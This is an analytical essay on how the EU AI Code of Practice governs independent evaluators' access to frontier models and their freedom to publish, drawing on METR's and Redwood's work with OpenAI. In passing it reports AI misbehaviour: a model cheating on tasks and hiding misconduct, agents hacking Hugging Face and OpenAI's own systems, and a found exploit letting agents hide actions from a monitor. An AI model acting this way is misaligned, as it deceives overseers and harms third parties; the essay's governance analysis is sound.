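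METR estimated that the software tasks OpenAI's models could complete half the time six months later would take a skilled person at most 20 hours. This required guessing how long OpenAI might have had similarly capable models internally before releasing this one, and METR chose 60 days. OpenAI then shared confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers can't see that information, and OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a more worrying limit based on it.

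### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI sent it updated answers to some of its questions about risk and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. METR (2026) doesn't state how much time METR had for the evaluation, so readers can't compare it with the 20 business days in the Code's example.

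The publication terms were almost the same as in November. The evaluation took place under a standard NDA, OpenAI had to approve the text, and METR again described an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public.

These terms mattered more than usual because the results depended on how METR counted cheating. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

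METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores weren't public, one of the main grounds for this reassuring conclusion was information that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI could have blocked an alarming conclusion if the scores had supported one.

There is no sign that OpenAI used this power. The report describes Sol's cheating and its tendency to conceal misbehaviour, which do not flatter the company. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI was detecting and reporting problems. But a published report can only show that OpenAI approved that report.

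Earlier agreements gave METR even less freedom. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the first tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots under NDAs, in which METR had no right or responsibility to share its findings outside the companies.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Measure 7.4 doesn't directly apply because this was an investigation of an incident, but the agreement shows another way for a company and an evaluator to handle secrets.

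The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The agreed scope was seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and covered 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. OpenAI later said that agents had used similar message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. Both activities were outside the agreed scope.

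OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. In return, the investigators could describe the general terms of the agreement and put a statement about the redactions at the top. In it, they wrote that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. As Sato points out, METR had also stated in its GPT-5 report that the redactions did not affect its conclusions. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators also mark many of the redactions where they occur, so readers can see what kind of information is missing.

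Some of the cuts still make the report harder to check. The private version contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. In one footnote, the investigators calculate that the records were missing 7.5% of the agents' running time after they joined the message board, then say that this figure is too high. The main text puts the loss at 3–4%, but readers can't check the correction because OpenAI redacted the reasons for it.

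Wijk and colleagues report that they sent OpenAI six drafts between 1 and 21 August, and that OpenAI replied with feedback, redactions or edits four times. They didn't see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, although OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their work informed its analysis. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

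The exchanges over drafts also helped the investigators. Their second draft warned that they might have missed important events, because their roughly 285 transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their calculation, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to study about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators believe the final set covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The freedom to publish a limitation may have helped them more here than any clause about access, since OpenAI could address the criticism only by providing more data.

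The edits to the Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback went further than those to METR's model evaluations. METR said it hadn't changed the tone of its report on Sol in response to OpenAI's review. The Hugging Face investigators made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims.

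Self-censorship may be a bigger problem than the formal right to redact, because readers can see where text was redacted but not where an author decided to soften a sentence. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free computing credit from them (about $400,000 worth in this investigation). It also can't do this kind of work if they stop inviting it.

A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The comparison is useful, but the Board gets its access from a statute, and a company that can refuse an investigation can usually set conditions on it.

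### How the terms compare

While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were testing a system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Each sent one researcher to work on OpenAI's premises and devices, with access to its internal code and documents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

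| METR's work with OpenAI | Access | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Model's reasoning, answers to checklist | No more than 3 weeks of continuous access | NDA, OpenAI's approval needed |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two versions, visible reasoning, answers to checklist | Two weeks | NDA, OpenAI's approval needed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, updated answers | Not given | NDA, OpenAI's approval needed |
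| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, message board records, talks with nine researchers | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact, and the report flags important redactions |
| Monitoring system, October 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | 21 July to 11 August | Broad summary only, with no independent disclosure of redactions |

The deepest access in the table came with the least freedom to publish. This makes some sense, since a researcher who reads a company's code sees more secrets than one who sends prompts to a model. But a company could offer deeper access in exchange for silence, and an evaluator might reasonably accept less access in order to publish more. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

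### Why companies want to review reports

METR partly agrees with the companies. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with evaluators in confidence, and that it is "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. Without such a check, companies would probably share less. OpenAI, for example, might not have answered METR's questions about training if the answers could have become public the next week.

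Rivals could, for example, use large amounts of raw reasoning text to train their own models, and even short extracts may reveal something about how a company trains its models. This is a strong reason not to publish a thousand transcripts, but a weaker reason to allow 30 quotations instead of 100. Still, some of the other 70 may have been sensitive in ways outsiders can't judge.

The Straits Times reports that companies also fear evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Evaluators can be targets for thieves, too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. It describes both as near misses and says it increased its spending on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. These risks are good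 reasons for a company to ask about an evaluator's security, but they don't justify a veto over publication, which wouldn't have stopped either attack.

Some details of an evaluation could be dangerous to publish. A report on hacking might contain a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a biology report might explain which step of a weapons recipe the model got right. An evaluator can usually leave out these details and keep the conclusion, for example by reporting that the model solved 40 of 50 tasks without describing them. The danger justifies removing specific passages or delaying them until someone has fixed the flaw, but rarely withholding the overall result.

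Company staff can quickly correct an evaluator's factual mistakes, which is a good reason to let them check a report before release. METR knew that its copy of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might have a bug only because OpenAI told it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and found out on their third visit that it was an agent's name. But an evaluator can get corrections by showing the company a draft, without giving it the power to block the final version.

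### What evaluators lose

The main worry on the other side is selective disclosure. Suppose a company commissions ten evaluations, six reassuring and four alarming, and blocks two of the alarming ones. The public sees six reassuring reports out of eight and concludes that 75% of the tests went well, when the true figure is 60%. Checking the published reports one by one wouldn't reveal the problem, because each could be accurate.

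This does limited damage to a single report by an evaluator with a good reputation. METR's description of Sol's cheating is just as informative whether or not OpenAI could have blocked it. The damage is greater when people treat outside testing itself as evidence of safety, or when they draw conclusions from an evaluator's silence. An evaluator that says nothing may have found nothing, may never have tested the model, or may not have permission to speak.

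Once lost, an evaluator's credibility is also hard to recover. METR tells its readers about OpenAI's legal rights even though it says the company never used them against its conclusions. This disclosure helps, but readers still have to rely on an informal understanding they can't see. An evaluator without METR's record would find it much harder to persuade anyone that the company had only checked for trade secrets.

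Companies can offer evaluators better terms without making their secrets public. When Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). A reviewer with both drafts can judge whether the redacted text would change a reader's view.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research also goes further than the terms for Sol. According to Apollo's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses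 to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

These terms still let OpenAI remove evidence, but a reader would normally know that something was missing and why it mattered. The Code could have required this much disclosure in Measure 7.4 without forcing any company to reveal a trade secret.

### Going to the authorities instead

An evaluator that can't publish may still want to warn the AI Office. The Code gives it no direct channel before release, because the signatory chooses whether evaluators send the Office their own account of the access they had. Evaluators can contact the Office anyway, but doing so could breach their NDA or lose them future access. METR already advises the Office on loss-of-control risks under a paid contract (METR), so it would probably have contacts there.

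Measure 8.3 of the Code offers some protection. It commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. One of its example indicators of such a culture, point (7), is that the signatory doesn't retaliate against anyone who publishes information about its models' systemic risks or gives it to competent authorities. The person must have acquired the information through work for the signatory and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation includes legal action as well as dismissal, so a lawsuit for breaking an NDA could count.

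Point (7) is weak because it is only an example of an indicator of a healthy risk culture. A signatory that sued an evaluator could still claim that its risk culture was healthy in other respects, though it would struggle to convince the AI Office. The Code also gives the evaluator no claim it could bring in court.

The law offers firmer protection. Article 87 of the AI Act applies Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblower Directive, to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Article 87 began to apply on 2 August 2026, after METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but before the Hugging Face report. Recital (d) of the Code confirms that Measure 8.3 doesn't affect obligations under the Directive.

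| Who wants to report | Measure 8.3, point (7) | Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company's employee | Covered | Covered |
| An evaluator's employee | Probably covered | Covered if they learned of the breach through their work |
| The evaluator as an organisation | Unclear | Not as a reporter, but protected if a connected person reports |

Under the Directive, a reporting person must be a natural person, or human being. The definition covers employees, self-employed people, volunteers and people who work for contractors, among others. A METR researcher who learns of an infringement while testing a model should qualify, even though METR doesn't charge for the work. METR itself can't be a whistleblower, but Article 4(4) extends the protective measures to legal entities that a reporting person works for, so OpenAI couldn't lawfully punish METR for a report by one of its staff. An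 evaluator that wants this protection would therefore be wise to have a named employee submit the report instead of sending it in its own name.

Point (7) of the Code's measure refers to "any person", which could include an organisation. It also requires the information to come from work performed for the signatory. This wording lets a company argue that an unpaid, independent evaluator doesn't work for it, though that argument seems weak when the company invited the evaluator in to meet its own commitments.

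Under Article 21 of the Directive, people who report aren't liable for breaking an NDA or other restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach. Under Article 24, a contract can't waive these rights. The Directive also prohibits companies from blacklisting people or cancelling their service contracts early in retaliation. If a reporting person suffers harm and takes the company to court, the company has to prove that it acted for justified reasons other than the report.

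The Directive protects reports of breaches of the law, but a dangerous model isn't a breach in itself. If METR found that a model was very good at hacking, and the company had properly assessed and mitigated the risk, there might be nothing to report under the Directive. If the company had hidden the result from the AI Office, the case for protection would be much stronger. Point (7) covers information about systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken the law, but its guarantee is weaker.

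The second limit is that the Directive generally protects people who go public only if they have first reported to the authorities and received no appropriate response, normally within three months. There are exceptions, such as for an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An evaluator who learned of a serious infringement a week before a release might be able to use that exception, but at considerable risk, since a court could later disagree about how imminent the danger was.

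The hardest problem for METR may be that the Directive takes effect through the national laws of EU member states, while both METR and OpenAI are based in California. If OpenAI sued METR there for breaking an NDA, the court might give little weight to a European rule that protects the disclosure. An evaluator based in the EU, with a contract under a member state's law, would be much safer.

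## Access after release and the 30-business-day limit on delaying publication

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports on models that were not yet on sale. Once a model is on the market, evaluators can get better terms under Measure 3.5 of the Code, which covers post-market monitoring from a model's release until the signatory retires it. The monitoring should show whether the model's risks are still acceptable and whether the signatory needs to update its Model Report.

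Measure 3.5 lists 11 example methods, such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums and paying bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). Signatories only have to take these examples into account. Giving independent external evaluators access to the model is a separate and firmer commitment, which has no equivalent in the AI Act. A company that pays bug bounties still has to offer this access.

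### Which versions evaluators can use

In the European Commission's final text, signatories give an "adequate number" of evaluators "adequate free access" to:

- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the systemic risk in question
- that version's chains of thought, if available
- the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations for that risk, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, with its chains of thought as available

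Which version an evaluator should get depends on the risk it is testing for. If a company sells a large general model and a smaller one that is better at hacking, a cybersecurity group should get the smaller model and a biosecurity group the larger one.

"If available" is more likely to exclude models that don't write out their reasoning than models whose raw reasoning is hidden from customers. A company that hides its model's reasoning might argue that the chains of thought aren't "available", but that reading would make the second item almost pointless, because evaluators could already see whatever customers see. The Measure also mentions hidden chains of thought as something that outsiders can't observe and signatories could monitor.

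The words "if it exists" suggest that a company doesn't have to build a helpful-only version for evaluators. It would still have to share the least restricted version it has, such as the ordinary model with its filters switched off. The number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures can differ for each item on the list. A company could give 40 researchers access to the released version, 15 access to its chains of thought and three organisations access to the helpful-only version, which would do the most damage if misused.

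Unlike Appendix 3.4, the list doesn't include activations or gradients, so an evaluator may get shallower access after release than before it, but should have much more time. Measure 3.5 sets no minimum period like the 20 business days, but it also sets no end date, and its link to post-market monitoring suggests that access should last as long as the model is on sale. An evaluator could spend three months building a test that Apollo could not have attempted in its three days with GPT-6 Astra.

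A signatory can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters for download. The Code adds "including transport" to the on-site option, so evaluators probably shouldn't have to pay for the journey. Publishing the parameters gives everyone white-box access to the released version. It may not cover the helpful-only version, which would be reckless to publish, so the signatory might need to provide access to that version another way.

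"Free" most naturally means free of charge, which leaves open how much free use is adequate. Asking a model 200 questions 40 times each costs little, but thousands of hours of simulated hacking can cost more than a small non-profit can afford. If a company gave every evaluator the same small credit, the access would be free but arguably not adequate for the hacking test.

Signatories also publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". This is one of the few commitments in the Code that outsiders can check without seeing a Model Report. However, the Measure sets no deadline for answering applications and doesn't require companies to explain rejections.

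A signatory doesn't have to give access after release for a risk on which its model counts as similarly safe or safer. This exemption also applies to testing before release, but the one for companies that searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one applies only before release. Smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

### What a company may do with the results

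Before release, signatories need an evaluator's express permission to store or analyse test inputs and outputs. After release, they can do so without permission, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. They also agree not to train their models on the inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission.

Taken literally, the first restriction would stop a company from searching an evaluator's results for marketing material. The second is narrower than it looks because the Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which excludes a small filter that scans requests. If an evaluator finds 30 prompts that get past a model's biological safeguards, the company needs permission to train the model to refuse them. But it could probably train its filter on them without asking, since this would help to mitigate the risk.

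This makes sense for safety, but the evaluator would then need new prompts to test whether the company has fixed the underlying weakness.

### The promise not to retaliate

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Legal retaliation would include suing an evaluator for breaking the terms of use, and technical retaliation would include closing its account. The promise doesn't explicitly include commercial retaliation, such as declining to hire an evaluator for the next pre-release test because the company disliked its report. A small organisation may worry about that more than a lawsuit. Measure 8.3 covers retaliation "in any form", but it is a much weaker commitment.

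The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory expressly permits it.
2. They don't intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as legally feasible.
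3. They don't intentionally do anything with their access that would seriously endanger the public.
4. They don't use their findings to threaten the signatory, its users or others in the value chain. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat.
5. They follow the signatory's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure.

Under the fourth condition, an evaluator can tell a company that it will publish on the agreed date whether or not the company has fixed the problem, but the evaluator can't demand money for not publishing.

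The word "intentionally" in the first three conditions protects evaluators who cause harm by accident. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. Such an evaluator would probably keep its protection, because it didn't intend the model to exceed those boundaries. But the company might argue that the evaluator intentionally ran a hacking agent behind weak barriers, and that this was the dangerous activity. The wording can support either reading, so it would be wise for both sides to agree on containment measures in writing before testing starts.

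Automatic enforcement is a more common problem. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company may warn users it suspects of a violation, or throttle, suspend or terminate their access. An evaluator who sends hundreds of questions about pathogens looks suspicious. If software closes the account, the evaluator loses access, but the company can say that nobody retaliated, since retaliation normally implies a motive. A signatory could avoid this by registering evaluators' accounts in advance and exempting them from automatic suspension.

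Researchers were asking for this kind of protection before the Code existed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbour for good-faith, public-interest research that follows established practice for disclosing security flaws, and to a technical safe harbour that protects the same research from account termination. The Code makes the same distinction in its phrase "legal or technical retaliation".

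Longpre and colleagues' most important condition was that companies shouldn't judge a researcher's good faith "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. The Code goes some way towards this, because its five conditions are public and the AI Office can form its own view of whether an evaluator met them. But the company still makes the first judgement, and the evaluator has no right of appeal. Stanford University's HAI research institute published a policy brief on the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which treats justifications and appeals as part of fair enforcement when it compares the protections around seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

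The Code also protects fewer people than the safe-harbour proposal. Its promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which in context seems to mean those the signatory has selected. The safe-harbour proposal would cover a doctoral student who tests a model through an ordinary paid account, but the Code probably would not. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has asked for "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" in future versions of the Code (*Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*).

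### Counting 30 business days

The fifth condition includes a limit on delaying publication. A signatory's disclosure procedure has to specify "at least" that the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days from the date it is made aware of the findings. The company can choose a shorter period. The period runs out whether or not the company replies, so it can't block publication indefinitely by staying silent.

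Suppose an evaluator reports a finding to a signatory on Monday 7 September 2026. If the count starts the next day, the 30th business day is Monday 19 October, and the evaluator can publish by then. The Code doesn't define "business day", so a company that counted American working days might claim 20 or 21 October, because 7 September is Labor Day and 12 October is Columbus Day. The evaluator can avoid this dispute by stating the date in its first message and asking the company to confirm it.

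If the evaluator reports a second weakness on 28 September, the company can delay publication of that finding until 9 November. The company may suggest publishing both findings together, but the evaluator would do better to keep the reports separate, since the delay period for the first finding began three weeks earlier.

Six weeks is long enough for a developer to release new models. If the finding of 7 September concerned GPT-6 Astra, the public might not hear of it until almost four weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which might have the same weakness.

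However, the limit of 30 business days, or 42 calendar days, is fairly strict by the standards of computer security. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period. That period has traditionally been 45 days for the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles such reports, and 90 days for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws.

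There is a good case for the shorter period, because a software maker has to write a fix and then wait for millions of users to install it, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can update a filter for everyone at once. The argument is weaker when the fix requires retraining the model, which may take more than six weeks, including checks for side effects. If anyone can download the model's parameters, the company can't fix the copies people already have, so a longer delay would do little to protect the public from them.

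An evaluator under Measure 3.5 also has less power than a security researcher who bought the software. The company sets the evaluator's deadline, within the Code's limit, and controls access to the helpful-only version, whereas the researcher can normally choose the deadline and run the next test without the maker's cooperation.

### Arguing for a longer delay

A signatory can delay publication beyond 30 business days if this is "exceptionally necessary". The Code gives one example, where publishing the findings would materially increase the systemic risk.

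Suppose the finding of 7 September is that the evaluator got past the model's safeguards on 42 of 50 restricted biology questions. The draft report gives this number and describes the questions in general terms, but it contains no prompts or answers and doesn't explain the method. On 12 October the company asks the evaluator to delay publication until January, when the company expects to have a new filter.

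The company could argue that publishing the success rate is dangerous. Someone who has failed to get past the safeguards might give up, but a published rate of 84% would encourage them to keep trying, and to choose this model over its competitors. An attack with a biological weapon could kill so many people that even a small rise in its probability might count as material. The company could also cite the Precautionary Principle, which signatories recognise in the Code as important where the evidence about a risk is incomplete.

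The evaluator would reply that the rise in risk has to be material, and that a bare number saves serious attackers little work, since they already assume that safeguards can fail. Publication could also reduce the risk by prompting other companies to check their own filters, or by warning a laboratory that relies on the model to refuse such questions. If every report of a failed safeguard qualified for the exception, the 30-business-day limit would protect only the findings that companies don't mind having published.

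The evaluator can also base an argument on the rest of the Code. Signatories keep a model on the market only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the safeguards are so weak that publishing the weakness would be dangerous, the company has reason to doubt that determination, and it may have to update its Model Report, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company that calls a finding too dangerous to publish can therefore hardly tell the AI Office that its risk determination is unaffected.

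The company could resolve this contradiction by saying that the risk is acceptable only while few people know about the weakness. That position has some merit, since security teams rely on it for short periods while they prepare a fix. But it gets weaker with every week that the model stays on sale unchanged, because others may discover the same method on their own.

On balance, the evaluator has the better case for publishing the number on 19 October. The company would have a much stronger case for delay if the report included the prompts, since anyone could copy them. Even then, the evaluator could publish the number on time and hold back the method until the new filter is working. The exception applies to "disclosure of the findings", and removing the dangerous part of a finding may make a longer delay unnecessary.

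The Code doesn't name anyone to settle such a dispute or set a maximum for the longer timeline, which favours the company. If the evaluator publishes on 19 October and the AI Office later sides with the company, the evaluator has broken the fifth condition and lost the promise of non-retaliation. If the company insists on January and the AI Office later sides with the evaluator, the company has broken a voluntary commitment, but it has still delayed publication. The evaluator could write to the AI Office well before the deadline, although Measure 3.5 doesn't require the Office to answer.

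### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest signatories, have published terms that outsiders can compare with Measure 3.5. These terms do not show what Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or Mistral AI do.

On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, possibly including independent evaluators. The document contains no criteria for applications, no promise of free access and no mention of the 30-business-day limit. OpenAI may still have such arrangements, since a summary can leave things out. But selection criteria are supposed to be public, and a researcher wanting to apply would reasonably look for them here.

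OpenAI has named several of its external evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, and includes extracts from its contracts. These cover testing before release, so they don't show how OpenAI would treat an evaluator under Measure 3.5. They do show what would have to change:

- **Versions:** By default OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release, and it provides a helpful-only version when an evaluation requires one. Under Measure 3.5, the least restricted version is part of the standard offer.
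- **Publication:** In one extract, researchers can publish non-commercial work based on generally available versions without approval, but need written approval for results from any other version. OpenAI doesn't release helpful-only versions to the public, so those results would still need approval after the launch.
- **Time limit:** The same extract ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Under Measure 3.5, a company normally has to stop blocking publication after six weeks.

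Anthropic has also named AISI, CAISI and METR as evaluators (Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*), but it doesn't link their work to Measure 3.5. Its closest match to the Measure is a program that gives researchers free credits for its standard models, described in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. Researchers can apply if they work on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority, which is loosely a published criterion. The program excludes "non-standard or nonpublic models", so participants can't get a helpful-only version through it.

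Both companies also loosen some safeguards for approved users. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives approved users more detailed answers on biology that has both beneficial and harmful uses, while still blocking help with weapons. These schemes are for people who want to use the model in their work. A biosecurity evaluator would learn something from the looser version, but not what the model could do for a weapons programme if all safeguards were removed.

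| Scheme | What it provides | What Measure 3.5 would add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researcher credits | Free use of standard models | Least restricted version |
| Anthropic's verification programmes | Adjusted safeguards in selected fields | Free access for evaluators, least restricted version |
| OpenAI's life science programme | Fewer refusals on biology, with monitoring for abuse | Free access for evaluators, version without the remaining blocks |
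| OpenAI's early access for safety researchers (December 2024) | Forthcoming models through an API, for safety research only | Access after release, protection from losing it |

OpenAI's early access scheme predates the Code. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to review researchers' prompts and the model's answers to enforce its terms, and to stop providing access. Measure 3.5 would still let OpenAI read the tests, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and would bar it from cutting off an evaluator as punishment for the results.

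The terms of Anthropic's bug bounty for safety flaws contrast most sharply with Measure 3.5. Participants agree that Anthropic may use, store, share and publish everything they submit indefinitely, for purposes that include "model development" (Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). They must also keep information about the models and the programme confidential, except where the terms expressly allow disclosure. Under Measure 3.5, an evaluator would decide whether Anthropic could train on its tests, and Anthropic could normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

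These terms don't necessarily break the Code. The Measure lists bug bounties separately from access for evaluators, and Anthropic could argue that people who accept the terms have given express permission for training. That argument would be weak if Anthropic put the same clause in a contract with an independent evaluator. An evaluator who must give permission to take part has little choice, and the rule that companies use evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate risk has no exception for permission.

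Access after release matters most for harmful manipulation. In its framework, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and believes that measures such as monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing the model beforehand. If so, an outside researcher who studies propaganda gains little from the 20 business days before a launch and needs the longer access that Measure 3.5 provides.

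## How the drafts of the Code changed these terms, and why providers objected

The limit of 30 business days is the third figure the Code's drafters tried. Independent experts wrote the Code in about nine months and published three drafts for comment before the final text of July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the first two appeared on 14 November and 19 December 2024; the third followed in March 2025. The drafts are not binding, but they matter when a company and an evaluator disagree about the final wording, because an evaluator can hardly claim a right that the experts wrote down and then deleted.

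### November 2024: outside testing with no exemptions

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of their systemic-risk models, by testers such as the AI Office and suitable third parties (quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*). The testing was meant to measure risks more accurately and to give people outside the company some assurance. Testers might also review evidence the company had collected.

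The passage contains no exemptions and does not specify how long testers should have or what they should receive. A company releasing a modest update would have needed outside testers as much as one releasing a new flagship model, unless "sufficient" could mean none.

The Decoder pointed out problems that companies later raised. The AI Act doesn't provide for outside audits of this kind. Recital 114, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act without creating duties, only mentions adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Testers would also learn a great deal about the models and have to keep it confidential, and it was unclear whether the AI Office had the expertise to do any testing.

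The Decoder reads the Act as allowing the Commission to make outside testing compulsory by giving the Code general validity across the EU. The Commission still calls the Code voluntary, but companies commenting on the draft had some reason to treat it as possible law.

### December 2024: fewer tests, more rights for the testers

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs explain their changes. Some respondents had wanted stricter rules on outside testing, and others had wanted the measure to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few evaluators and that tests could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company couldn't release a model until an outsider approved it.

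The chairs responded by limiting outside testing to some risks. A company needed outside testing if it couldn't show that its model posed no more risk than the systemic-risk models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to test the risk itself, for example because the test drew on sensitive national security information.

The comparison with the market left a large gap, because a company could have released a model far more capable than its last one without an outside test. For example, a company's new model might solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 15% for its predecessor. If a rival already sold a model with the same score and similar safeguards, the company could have argued that its own model added no risk to the market.

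The chairs also tried to ease providers' concerns about pre-approval. Results from external assessors would go into the Model Report, which was due only at release. A company could reject an assessor's conclusions as long as it recorded the disagreement in the report.

Evaluators who were given access would have had strong rights before a model's release. Companies would have provided them with enough time, compute and engineering support, and worked towards giving more of them grey-box and white-box access after weighing the security risks. Companies would also have guaranteed not to retain the tests, not to retaliate (such as by restricting access to the model), and to leave evaluators "the ability to independently report results". If the guarantee of independent reporting had survived, OpenAI could hardly have kept a right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and still claimed to follow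 the Code.

After release, companies would have set up a safe harbour for outside assessors with "secure and non-restrictive access to deployed models", subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. Under performance indicators that the chairs called preliminary, evaluators would get access within 30 days of a formal request and could publish 60 days after notifying the company. A safe harbour policy would protect them from "legal or financial consequences".

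### The objection to "non-restrictive" access

Two position papers on the drafts, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, present the providers' case. Neither names the company behind it, and they overlap enough that one author may have written both. They are good evidence of the arguments providers made, but they don't show how many providers made them or whether any of those providers later signed the Code.

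The main complaint about access is in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. The lobbyists objected to providers giving evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and compute. They thought this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which a company gives selected assessors access before or after release, subject to strict guidelines and to security and confidentiality restrictions. They wanted the Code to recognise other ways of involving outsiders after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

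This was a fair description of normal practice, and METR's agreements with OpenAI fit it closely. It was a less convincing reason to keep that practice, since the Act's standard is the state of the art rather than what is common.

The lobbyists' description of the draft was also somewhat unfair. They left out the word "secure" and the rules of engagement, and the draft mentioned formal requests only in its indicator for models already on the market. But under another measure, companies would promise time, compute and engineering support to "all model evaluators", internal and external, with no distinction between those they had hired and those who had applied. A company could reasonably worry that any qualified academic who wrote in would be entitled to its engineers' help.

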